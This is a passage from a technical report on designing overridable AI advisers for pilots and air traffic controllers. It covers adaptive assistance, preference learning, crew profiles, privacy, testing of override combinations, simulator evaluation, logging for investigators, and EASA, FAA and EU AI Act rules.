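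An adaptable system is easier to predict, but the pilot has to adjust it. For example, several pilots never used the sliders on NASA's diversion planner. People also took longer over each flight-plan change with the version that had sliders, although its other added features may also have slowed them down.

An adaptive system relieves the pilot of this work but has to detect when the pilot needs help. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) identifies when and how to trigger support as the main design challenges. If the system gets this wrong, it may rearrange a display the pilot is using, although the pilots who tried the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate tolerated such mistakes.

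None of these trials compared an adaptable version of a system with an adaptive one, so they don't show which is better for workload, awareness or trust. Designers can still choose between them based on the harm a wrong change would do. If the adviser wrongly switches from speech to text while the pilot is on the radio, the mistake does little harm, and the pilot may have no hand free to make the change manually. If it changes the weights behind a recommendation, the pilot may not notice. The system should therefore adapt presentation automatically and leave the weights and thresholds to the user. For changes between speech and other channels, EASA suggests a hybrid under HF-25, in which the system proposes the change and the user can override it.

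### Handing over tasks

In Objective HF-09, EASA asks for a system that can change the division of tasks during the flight, or accept a change from the user. EASA notes that airline policy currently sets the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. With collaborative AI, it expects designers to define roles and tasks during development, and it wants airlines to be able to tailor the system to their needs. An individual pilot's preference therefore has to fit within a division of labour that designers and airlines have largely settled.

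One reason for this order is that a team can miss a task when one member thinks another is doing it. EASA warns of an error of omission in which the user believes the system is doing a job that the agreed division gives to the user. If each pilot had a personal division of tasks, a first officer might assume that the adviser was checking the runway condition because it did so on yesterday's flight. Any change in the division must therefore be announced.

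The Controller adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), a European research prototype for air traffic control, tries out ways of making such changes. It handles routine support tasks, such as preparing a change of transponder code, and leaves the job of keeping aircraft apart to the controller. It has three modes:

- **Manual:** the controller assigns every task, while the assistant monitors and informs.
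- **Proactive-Light:** the assistant offers to take a task and waits for approval.
- **Proactive-Strong:** the assistant announces that it is taking a task and proceeds unless the controller vetoes it.

The software chooses the mode from the traffic, the task load and an estimate of the controller's mental state, each rated low, medium or high for the present and the near future. It scores each of them as

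S = w₁ × current level + w₂ × predicted level

where the levels count as 1, 2 and 3 and the weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores decides whether to change mode. With equal weights, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give a score of 2.5. Suppose the system enters Proactive-Light at 2.5 and returns to Manual at 1.5. If the forecast drops to medium, the score falls to 2.0 and the mode stays the same. With a single threshold of 2.5, a forecast that alternated between medium and high could keep switching the mode back and forth. CODA also makes the score stay past a threshold for a minimum time. If the estimate of mental state is missing or unreliable, the system may not enter Proactive-Strong at all.

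Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops with eight expert controllers in all. Controllers accepted delegation of routine tasks in principle but objected to details of the veto. The prototype gave them five seconds to veto a task, which they called much too short. They asked for 10 or preferably 15, and for the right to take a task back until the assistant had started it. They also wanted about five minutes' notice of mode changes. The criticism of the five-second limit came from a workshop that only two controllers attended. The workshops produced design requirements and did not measure workload, awareness or trust.

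The objection to a short veto probably applies even more strongly on a flight deck. Under a veto, silence counts as consent, so a pilot who spends 12 seconds reading back a clearance would miss a five-second veto window without having agreed to anything. An adviser could pause the countdown while the pilot is speaking on the radio. It should also use the veto only for tasks that are easy to reverse, such as fetching a weather report. Before changing anything that an alert depends on, it should ask for approval and treat silence as a refusal.

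The controllers also said that no task is always routine. A speed change that smooths the traffic flow may be suitable for CODA, but the controller should handle the same change when it keeps two aircraft apart. Similarly, a pilot's standing instruction to "always handle the weather checks" needs an exception for a storm on the approach path.

### Learning from a choice

An adviser can also infer a pilot's weights from the options the pilot chooses. In a logistic choice model, the probability that the pilot picks airport B over airport A depends on the difference between their scores:

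P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score A − score B))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a larger lead for B gives a higher probability. In the diversion example, starting weights of 6 for fuel, 2 for weather and 2 for facilities give airport A a score of 7.2 and airport B a score of 7.0. These weights are ten times the earlier ones. The ranking is the same, but larger weights mean the pilot's choices follow the scores more closely. The model gives B a chance of 1 / (1 + e^0.2), or 45 per cent, whereas with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 it would give 49.5 per cent.

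The pilot now picks B. The model adjusts each weight by

change = step size × (1 − P(B)) × (B's rating − A's rating)

The term 1 − P(B) measures how unexpected the choice was. With a step size of 1, it is 0.55:

| Factor | B's rating minus A's | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | −0.3 | −0.165 | 5.84 |
| Weather | 0.3 | 0.165 | 2.17 |
| Facilities | 0.5 | 0.275 | 2.28 |

B now scores 7.28 and A 7.24, so the chance of B rises to 51 per cent. A single choice has reversed the recommendation.

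Suppose, though, that the pilot chose B only because a passenger was ill and B had a hospital nearby. The model has no factor for illness, so it attributes the choice to fuel, weather and facilities. On the next flight everyone is well, but the adviser recommends B because it has wrongly inferred that fuel matters less to the pilot.

Adding the missing factor helps if it has a realistic weight from the start. If the model gives a nearby hospital a weight of 3 when someone is ill, and rates B 1 and A 0 on that factor, it predicts a 94 per cent chance that the pilot will choose B. When the pilot does so, the other weights barely change, to about 5.98, 2.02 and 2.03, because the model had already predicted the choice. On a flight with no illness, the chance of B is still only 46 per cent.

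If the hospital factor starts with a weight of zero, this protection is lost. The model raises that weight to 0.55 but still changes the other three as much as before, because one choice cannot show which of B's advantages mattered. Designers also can't anticipate every reason for a diversion. The adviser could therefore ask after landing whether the choice reflects a general preference, and leave the weights unchanged if the pilot doesn't answer.

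A smaller step also limits the damage from a misleading choice, but it slows learning. With a step size of 0.1, the pilot would have to choose B nine times in the same situation before the assistant ranked B first. Airline pilots seldom divert, so nine comparable choices could take many years. Simulator sessions could supply more, although a pilot may choose differently when an examiner is watching and no passengers are on board.

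### MUFASA

The best evidence on whether people accept advice that matches their own style comes from air traffic controllers, not pilots. Controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft every day, so researchers can record the same person solving similar problems many times.

In the MUFASA project, 16 controllers first solved simulated conflicts by hand. They later received suggestions that they believed came from automation. Leonardo Times explains that half were replays of the controller's own earlier solution and half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently. The researchers disguised the replays so controllers would not recognise them. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

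According to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own past decisions, or 23.8 per cent. They would therefore have disagreed about a quarter of the time with an adviser that had learned their past behaviour perfectly.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the reason with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved one conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. The controllers were fairly consistent, but how consistent depended on what the researchers compared. Some always turned the same aircraft, while others varied which aircraft they turned but always sent it behind the other. The original replays may therefore have copied a detail the controller did not care about rather than the principle behind the solution.

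Seven controllers consistently produced solutions in which aircraft A passed behind aircraft B, but when the researchers asked for their preference, none chose that arrangement and four chose the opposite one. An adviser based only on a questionnaire would not have matched how these controllers worked.

Distrust of machines may also have played a part. In a separate test, five experienced controllers received advice labelled as either human or automated. They accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so acceptance could not reveal a bias. But they rated identical solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own when they were labelled as human. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that a system's advice fits its user.

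The benefit of matching was smaller in this follow-up. The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in another style, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### MAHALO

A later European project, MAHALO, used machine learning to produce the advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested this advice with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts. Several weeks later, they received advice from one of three sources: a personal model that matched the controller's own solutions, a group model trained on all the controllers' solutions, and a model that sought short, safe routes regardless of anyone's preferences. The researchers also varied the explanation, from a line showing the new heading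 to a diagram with text.

Thirty-six conflicts per controller were too few to train a stable personal network, so the researchers built the personal models themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions. The experiment therefore tested the value of personal advice, not whether software could learn to give it. Learning could be even harder for diversion advisers, which would have far fewer choices to learn from.

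Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* that controllers were more likely to accept and agree with advice that suited them personally. The group model brought no such benefit. The most important factor was how far apart the advice kept the two aircraft compared with the distance the controller preferred. More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, but it made the intended distance easier to see, which helped controllers tell whether the advice suited them.

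This suggests having a pilot's adviser learn one meaningful quantity instead of a full set of weights. The equivalent of separation distance could be how much fuel a pilot likes to have left above the legal minimum. A single number is easier to learn from a few flights, and the pilot can read and correct it.

Both projects mainly measured how controllers responded to advice. Whether matching advice to individual pilots improves their decisions is a separate question, and a crew in an emergency works under different pressures from a controller in a short simulation.

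### Bad habits and stress

A model of a pilot's choices learns the poor ones as readily as the good ones. A captain who regularly accepts thin fuel margins would teach the assistant to recommend them. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that advice in the user's own style will sometimes reproduce human error.

The habit can also reinforce itself. Suppose the adviser recommends B after the single update above, and the pilot accepts because the recommendation looks reasonable. If the software counts this as a new choice, it raises B's weights again. After five choices of B with a step size of 1, the model gives B a 68 per cent chance, although in four of them the pilot may only have accepted the adviser's recommendation. The software should learn only from choices the pilot makes before seeing a recommendation.

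Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a system look for the best solution rather than merely imitate the user. They think it should take account of the user's preferences where appropriate and explain itself when it goes against them. They also want developers to check personalised advice against performance targets. In a diversion, showing the standard result beside the personal one would let captains see how their habits differ from the airline's weights.

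Westin and colleagues suggest that a new system could start by matching the user's style, then move gradually towards better solutions as trust grows, eventually training the user. This might improve decisions, but a pilot who expects personal advice could assume that a new recommendation still reflects their own judgement. The system should announce each change and let the pilot decline it.

Preferences also change with the situation. Cocchioni and colleagues note that the best solution for a person can depend on stress and fatigue. A pilot may favour B's facilities on a calm flight and the nearest runway when there is smoke in the cabin. If the model combines both kinds of choice, it may settle near 50 per cent and describe neither situation. Separate profiles for normal and emergency flight would avoid this, but for most pilots the model would have almost no emergency choices to learn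 from. In an emergency, the adviser should therefore return to the standard weights for that type of emergency and tell the crew about the change.

Another option is to measure stress directly. CODA's developers consider heart, skin, eye and brain signals, but the controllers asked to see only a plain fatigue alert, with details on request, because constant feedback about their own state could distract them. An estimate of stress is a reasonable basis for shortening a message, but it is too uncertain to justify changing what the adviser recommends.

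### Crews with two profiles

Two pilots making the same decision may have different profiles. For example, the captain's weights might be 6, 2 and 2, and the first officer's might be 4, 3 and 3.

| Weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| First officer's | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Average of the two | 6.75 | 7.25 |

The average of the two pilots' profiles favours B, but neither pilot holds the average view, and the single result hides their disagreement. Using the captain's profile respects the captain's authority, but when the captain says A and the adviser also recommends A, the first officer seems to face two independent opinions even though the second is only a copy of the first.

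The shared display should instead rank the airports with the airline's standard weights and mention the disagreement: "Captain's weights favour A, first officer's favour B. Difference: fuel." This gives the pilots something specific to discuss, and the captain still decides. Showing the disagreement should be optional, though, because a first officer may not want a machine to reveal it before they choose to raise it.

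The assistant can present information differently to each pilot, such as a full explanation to one and a single line to the other, as long as both work from the same facts. EASA considers it fundamental that both pilots use the same data sources, for instance when assessing the weather. If one display used wind data from a forecast and the other from a recent report, the pilots could disagree without knowing why.

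Personal profiles can also complicate a handover. Westin and colleagues point out that a controller who takes over from another has to understand what that person was doing and why, which is harder if each works with a different version of the automation. Relief pilots on long flights take over in the same way, so the adviser should show them which personal settings are active and return to the standard ones unless the new pilot loads a profile.

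### Who can see the profile

A personal profile could reveal how much fuel a pilot considers enough, how often they reject advice and how stress affects them. An airline could use it to improve training, but also to discipline a pilot or decide on a promotion. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the use of sensitive personal data among the ethical matters to consider but sets no rules for pilot profiles.

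Objective HF-28 in EASA's concept paper adds to the problem. It calls for the system to log users' errors so that designers can find common patterns and correct them, and for only the operator to be able to have the logs removed. This makes sense for improving the software, but if the operator is the airline, pilots would have no control over a record of their own mistakes.

Pilots who fear such a record may accept a recommendation they distrust because an override could count against them, or they may turn off the adviser's learning. In the first case, the adviser would learn false preferences, so poor privacy would make its advice worse.

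The adviser's data can be kept in different places. The pilot could carry the profile on a personal device and read, correct or delete it. The aircraft would record the overrides and active settings for each flight, because accident investigators may need to know why an alert did or did not sound. The maker could collect errors without names to improve the software, although an airline with few crews on a route could often work out who was flying. Heart, skin and brain signals are best not stored. If the system uses them to shorten a message, it can discard them immediately afterwards.

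## Testing and approving a system that can be overridden

When a pilot excludes an input, the adviser becomes a slightly different system from the one its maker tested with every input available. To get approval, the maker has to show that the adviser also works in the states pilots can put it into. There are usually far too many of these states to test with crews in a simulator.

### How many combinations to test

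Suppose pilots can exclude any of 20 elements. Each element is either in use or excluded, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If testers consider only those with at most two exclusions, the number is

1 + 20 + (20 × 19)/2 = 211

A computer that checks ten combinations a second would need about 29 hours to try all 1,048,576 combinations in one flight situation. For 10,000 situations, it would need 33 years. A crew that flew each combination for 20 minutes in a simulator would need 40 years for a single situation, but only 70 hours for the 211 combinations.

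In the situations they cover, the 211 tests reveal any fault that appears when pilots exclude one or two elements, but they miss faults that appear only when pilots exclude three. For example, suppose a terrain alert can take the aircraft's height from a radio altimeter, a satellite receiver or an air pressure sensor. If the crew excludes all three, the system should withdraw the alert, but a programming error could make it keep using the last stored height.

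If pilots excluded each element on 1 per cent of flights, independently of the others, about one flight in 1,000 would have three or more exclusions. But exclusions would tend to occur together, because one fault can make several readings look wrong, as the leak did on the Air Transat flight. Pilots are therefore most likely to create an untested combination on a flight where something has already gone wrong.

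Testing every set of three as well would raise the total to 1,351. Testers can use the dependency record to find the important combinations with fewer tests. Suppose the 20 elements feed five alerts, with four elements for each alert and none shared. Each alert then has 16 possible combinations of elements, and the 211 tests already include 11 of them. Testing the other five for each alert adds 25 tests, for a total of 236. These cover every combination of each alert's own elements, as long as the dependency record is complete.

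Running fewer tests would leave little of the adviser to test. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to try every pair of elements in all four states: both in use, both excluded, and either one excluded alone. But these combinations exclude ten elements on average, so the adviser would have withdrawn most of its functions.

The order of exclusions can also matter. If the software recalculates one figure from another, excluding the tank sensors and then the flow meters might give a different result from excluding them in the reverse order. Testing each pair in both orders adds 190 tests.

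### Four requirements that testers can check

Testers also need to know what counts as a failure. The table turns the behaviour that pilots need after an override into four requirements.

| Requirement | How to check it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No active alert rests on an excluded element | Change the excluded value and see whether any alert changes | The excluded tank reading still affects the aircraft's weight, and through it a speed alert |
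| Unrelated alerts stay the same | Run the same flight with and without the exclusion | Excluding the wet-surface figure also stops the check on touchdown speed |
| Pilots can see and undo every exclusion | Compare the display with the software's own list, then restore the element | A go-around clears the reminder from the display but leaves the exclusion in force |
| Rejected advice returns only with new evidence | Hold the inputs steady, then supply evidence that meets the re-raise condition | The diversion proposal returns after ten minutes with the same fuel figures |

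The first requirement can be written formally. For every alert a and every time t,

active(a, t) ⇒ support(a, t) ∩ excluded(t) = ∅

Here support(a, t) is the set of inputs and assumptions that alert a relies on at time t, directly or through intermediate results, and excluded(t) is the set of everything the pilots have excluded. The symbol ∩ means the elements that two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set. An active alert may therefore not rely on anything the pilots have excluded. An alert may continue if it has a second, independent justification that relies only on elements still in use. In practice, the requirement also needs a time limit for the software to recalculate, such as half a second after the pilot's confirmation.

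If the dependency record is missing an entry, software that relies on the record will pass this check while still using the excluded element. Testers can find such gaps by changing the excluded value. With the tank sensors excluded, they change the reading from 4,200 kg to 1,000 kg, and then to several other values. If an alert or recommendation changes, some part of the system still uses the reading. The only messages that may change are those from the monitor that tracks the excluded reading.

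A system that never raised an alert would meet the first requirement, so the second is just as important. The fourth requirement also needs two tests, one with steady inputs and one with a simulated fuel leak that grows. An adviser that never mentions fuel again after the pilot rejects its advice would pass only the steady-input test.

Testing by changing the excluded value also works on learned models. In its September 2026 paper, EASA notes that developers may be unable to describe the behaviour of data-driven systems fully by breaking down requirements, as they do for conventional software. A developer who can't write a complete rule for how a network recognises a runway can still require that no alert uses the network's result after the pilot has excluded it.

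The paper also covers AI-based tools that organisations use in their own work. If people or other software fully and independently verify a tool's output, EASA would not necessarily require the organisation to qualify the tool. For example, a maker might not have to qualify a language model that drafted the 236 tests if engineers checked each one. The maker would have to qualify the model if it relied on the model's output to decide that the adviser had passed.

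### Simulator evaluation with pilots

CS 25.1302 requires that qualified pilots trained to use the equipment can perform their tasks with it safely. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and it must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The maker of an adviser that pilots can override needs to test it against these requirements with crews in a simulator, because tests of the software cannot show whether crews understand what they have switched off.

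The pilots who test the system should resemble those who will use it. Company test pilots know the design too well to reveal what confuses a newcomer. A suitable group would include captains and first officers, recent recruits and veterans, and speakers with different accents if the system accepts speech. They should fly in pairs, as airline crews do.

The first thing to measure is how often crews override the system correctly and how often they do so incorrectly. Suppose crews make 200 decisions, and the adviser is wrong in 40 of them. The crews override 32 of the 40 wrong recommendations (80 per cent) and 16 of the 160 right ones (10 per cent). Their overall override rate is 24 per cent, but crews who could not tell good advice from bad would have the same overall rate if they rejected 24 per cent of each.

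When an override is a mistake, the time the crew takes to recover matters. In a fuel leak scenario, the clock could start when the system reports that the gap has grown and stop when the crew begins the leak checklist. Testers should compare both the average recovery time and the slowest crews' times with the time available. Forty seconds would be quick for a fuel leak but would have been too slow at Mount Salak, where the aircraft hit the ground 38 seconds after the first warning.

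To measure awareness, testers can freeze the simulator half an hour after an override, blank the displays and question each pilot separately. They should ask which elements are excluded and which dangers the system can no longer detect. The second question matters more, because a pilot may remember excluding the tank sensors and still expect a leak warning. The questions may prompt pilots to watch the reminders more closely, so testers should save the questions for the last flight or measure recovery times with other crews.

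Simulator trials can reveal common problems but cannot show that a dangerous mistake is rare. If 32 crews fly a scenario and none makes the mistake, the true rate could be as high as about 9 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, about 300 crews would have to fly the scenario without making it. The maker therefore also needs software limits, such as speed checks that keep running after a crew rejects the surface figure.

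### The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale

Test teams also need a consistent way to record what happens when a pilot intervenes. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, Joslin, an Embry-Riddle professor and former FAA scientist, points out that safety reporting mostly classifies pilots' errors and has no standard way to record when they prevent an accident. Joslin based the scale on two that test pilots already use, the Cooper-Harper scale for aircraft handling and the Bedford scale for workload.

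The rater answers a short series of yes-or-no questions to reach a whole-number score. The score depends mainly on what the pilot's intervention prevented, with 1 for a departure from normal flight, 3 for an abnormal condition and 5 for an emergency. These scores apply if an existing procedure was enough. If the pilot had to adapt or invent a procedure, the score goes up by one. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), the card also has space for a brief note that identifies the AI system and describes the intervention.

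Joslin tried the scale on reports that crews voluntarily sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. A search for words related to automation and intervention found 139 reports, which Joslin read to remove irrelevant ones. In one report, a flight director showed the aircraft on course when it was about to miss the runway, and the pilot's correction scored 5. In another, the pilot slowed an aircraft flying at 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250 knots, and the intervention scored 1. Scores ranged from 1 to 5, with roughly equal numbers of normal and emergency interventions.

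Joslin concludes that the scale appears to be a viable way to identify and categorise interventions. The evidence is limited because nobody had verified the reports, none of them described the system as AI, and they were a substitute for flight-test records that Joslin could not obtain. Before using the scale for certification, a test team should check that two raters give the same event the same score.

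The scale also has no score for an override that made things worse, such as the Mount Salak captain's decision to switch off a working warning, because it rates what the pilot prevented. Joslin's scoring rules place any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing at the emergency level. A captain who correctly changes the surface from wet to dry on approach could therefore score 5 for removing a nuisance alert. A test team could use the scale for interventions that prevented harm, and record separately whether each override was right.

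### What to log for investigators

After an accident, investigators need to know what the crew saw. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a position paper by the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), calls for a reliable way to reconstruct what a system showed its operator at any time, "without bias from the learning model". The system must therefore save its output during the flight. If investigators reran the model later, an updated version could give different advice, and a language model can word its answer differently even without an update.

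A useful log for an advisory system would contain:

- every input with its time, including values the pilots had excluded
- the versions of the software, the learned models and the databases
- each alert and recommendation exactly as the crew saw or heard it, with its dependency record
- each override, the system's read-back and the pilot's confirmation, change or undo
- each message that the system held back, with the rule that stopped it

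Designers could easily overlook the last item, because nothing happened on the flight deck. If an aircraft runs out of fuel without a second warning, investigators have to know whether the system failed to detect the growing gap or detected it and waited for stronger evidence. Only the second case would point to a badly chosen re-raise condition.

Most of this data is easy to store. A thousand numbers of eight bytes each, recorded every second for ten hours, take up 288 megabytes. Camera images need far more space, so the system could save only those from just before and after an alert or override.

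The makers would also like to use these logs to improve their systems, since an override marks a case where the advice may have been wrong. EASA wants developers to detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. ECA and IFALPA object to using pilots' data for development without their specific collective consent, and want an agreement that compensates pilots for the data's commercial value. They also want to prevent the data from being used against pilots in criminal or administrative proceedings. This protection would also keep the logs useful to makers, because pilots may hesitate to override if they fear how the record will be used.

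### How the EU AI Act reaches the flight deck

Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act sets out the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires a design that lets the person overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically.

These requirements do not apply directly to aircraft equipment. Aviation has its own safety law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, which the AI Act lists in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by the laws in that section, as the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. One of them, Article 108, amends the aviation regulation. Under the wording in EU (2024), the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission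 adopts airworthiness rules for AI systems that are safety components.

A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act extended this duty. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, it added the same wording to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including those on air operations, and left aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, but the high-risk requirements for products under Annex I apply only from 2 August 2028.

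Taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it. Article 14 lets the overseer reject an output but does not require the system to stop relying on the rejected fact. An advisory system with only a mute button could arguably comply, since the pilot could disregard its advice, but the wrong figure would stay in the calculation. Aviation rules would have to add a requirement that the system exclude rejected facts from its calculations.

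The duty covers only safety components. The 2026 amendment defines these more precisely, as components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A runway overrun alert clearly qualifies. Software that only suggests a smoother route for passengers' comfort probably does not, unless an error could leave the aircraft short of fuel.

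### EASA's proposals

EASA is turning these requirements into aviation rules in two stages. It published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Ryan describes it as general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses.

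The second proposal will fit the general standards into the rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but on 10 September Ryan still described it as a future step. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including those on initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew. The second proposal will therefore matter more than the first to the maker of a cockpit adviser, because it could determine what evidence the maker must provide and what training pilots need.

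EASA bases this rulemaking on Issue 02 of its concept paper. The proposed Issue 03, the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap, also covers reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and Level 3 systems. The maker of a dependency record would need Issue 03's guidance on symbolic AI, which is still a proposal. At Level 3, EASA expects the human user may be remote or absent, so there may be nobody on board to use a right to override.

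EASA's September paper calls for the pilot to have a clear and workable role that includes training, alerting, override and recovery. It says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role is realistic in abnormal operations. For an advisory system, the number of correct and incorrect overrides in a simulator would be much better evidence than a description of the controls.

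### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. If a fixed model passes the 236 tests, the results apply to every aircraft with the same version. The distinction matters for an adviser that adapts to its pilot, because a model that updates its weights after each flight may no longer match the version that was tested.

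A maker can avoid most of this problem by keeping the learning out of the alert logic. The maker can store the pilot's preferences as a few numbers within fixed limits, and test the adviser at the ends of each range and at several points between. The program that uses these numbers stays the same when they change.

Joslin sees the learning side as the larger gap. Flight tests normally use planned scenarios with known limits, whereas pilots are most valuable in situations that nobody foresaw. Joslin asks what happens the first few times such situations occur, before the system has learned from them. Letting pilots override the system is a partial answer, because they can reject advice based on an assumption that no longer holds.

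The roadmap sets no requirements of its own, so an applicant in the United States still has to meet the ordinary airworthiness rules and agree with the FAA on how to show compliance for anything new. The roadmap relies on industry standards for part of the method. The main one is a joint project of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE, which call it ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. It describes a process for developing machine learning for aircraft, from collecting data to verifying the trained model. Work on it has concentrated on models that are fixed before they enter service.

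A process standard of this kind can show that a developer trained and tested a model carefully, but it does not specify what the rest of the system should do when a pilot rejects the model's result. The maker has to write those requirements, and could follow every step of the process and still put a model that works well into a system that handles overrides badly.

### Authority and liability

Pilots' associations want regulation to set the limits on AI. ECA and IFALPA argue that an AI system should present options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and its level of confidence in them. They argue that the pilot should choose which option to take, if any, and start every action. Both associations consider "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can trace, unsuitable for use on board.

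The Hanover result supports part of this position, because most pilots who received only recommendations followed the bad advice. But a list of options is unsuitable when crews have only seconds to act. At Überlingen, the crews had 36 seconds and needed coordinated instructions. If a future collision avoidance system used AI, a strict ban on fixed outcomes would make it less safe. The rule makes more sense for decisions that leave the crew time to compare options.

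The demand for traceability should also be read more narrowly. Few people could follow every calculation in a neural network that finds a runway, but a pilot can see whether it has marked the runway's corners correctly. EASA asks for an explanation that suits the safety and operational context, which would allow such a system if its limits are known and its results can be checked. A system that advises on fuel would need to explain its reasoning much more clearly if the pilot had nothing to compare its result with.

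ECA and IFALPA warn that sharing decisions with an AI system could make it unclear whether the pilot or the system is responsible. People might then act to shift the blame instead of choosing the best outcome. For example, a manufacturer might design a system to warn too often, because a missed alert could lead to a lawsuit while a nuisance alert only annoys the crew. The associations argue that AI should have no more authority, and therefore no more liability, than any other aircraft system. They add that pilots who remain accountable must have matching control and understanding.

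Kairós, the maker of FOR-DEC AI, takes a similar view of authority. Ryan reports that the company also wants the crew to be able to trace the software's reasoning. This position fits the associations' demands, but it also suits a manufacturer, because a system that only advises leaves the decision with the pilot. EASA lists responsibility under advanced automation as a question for authorities to ask, but does not answer it.

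A captain is responsible for the decision to land, but the maker may still be liable for a defect, such as the adviser continuing to use a figure that the captain had excluded. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In such a claim, the dependency record and the log would be the main evidence because they would show whether the system had removed the figure or only silenced the alert.
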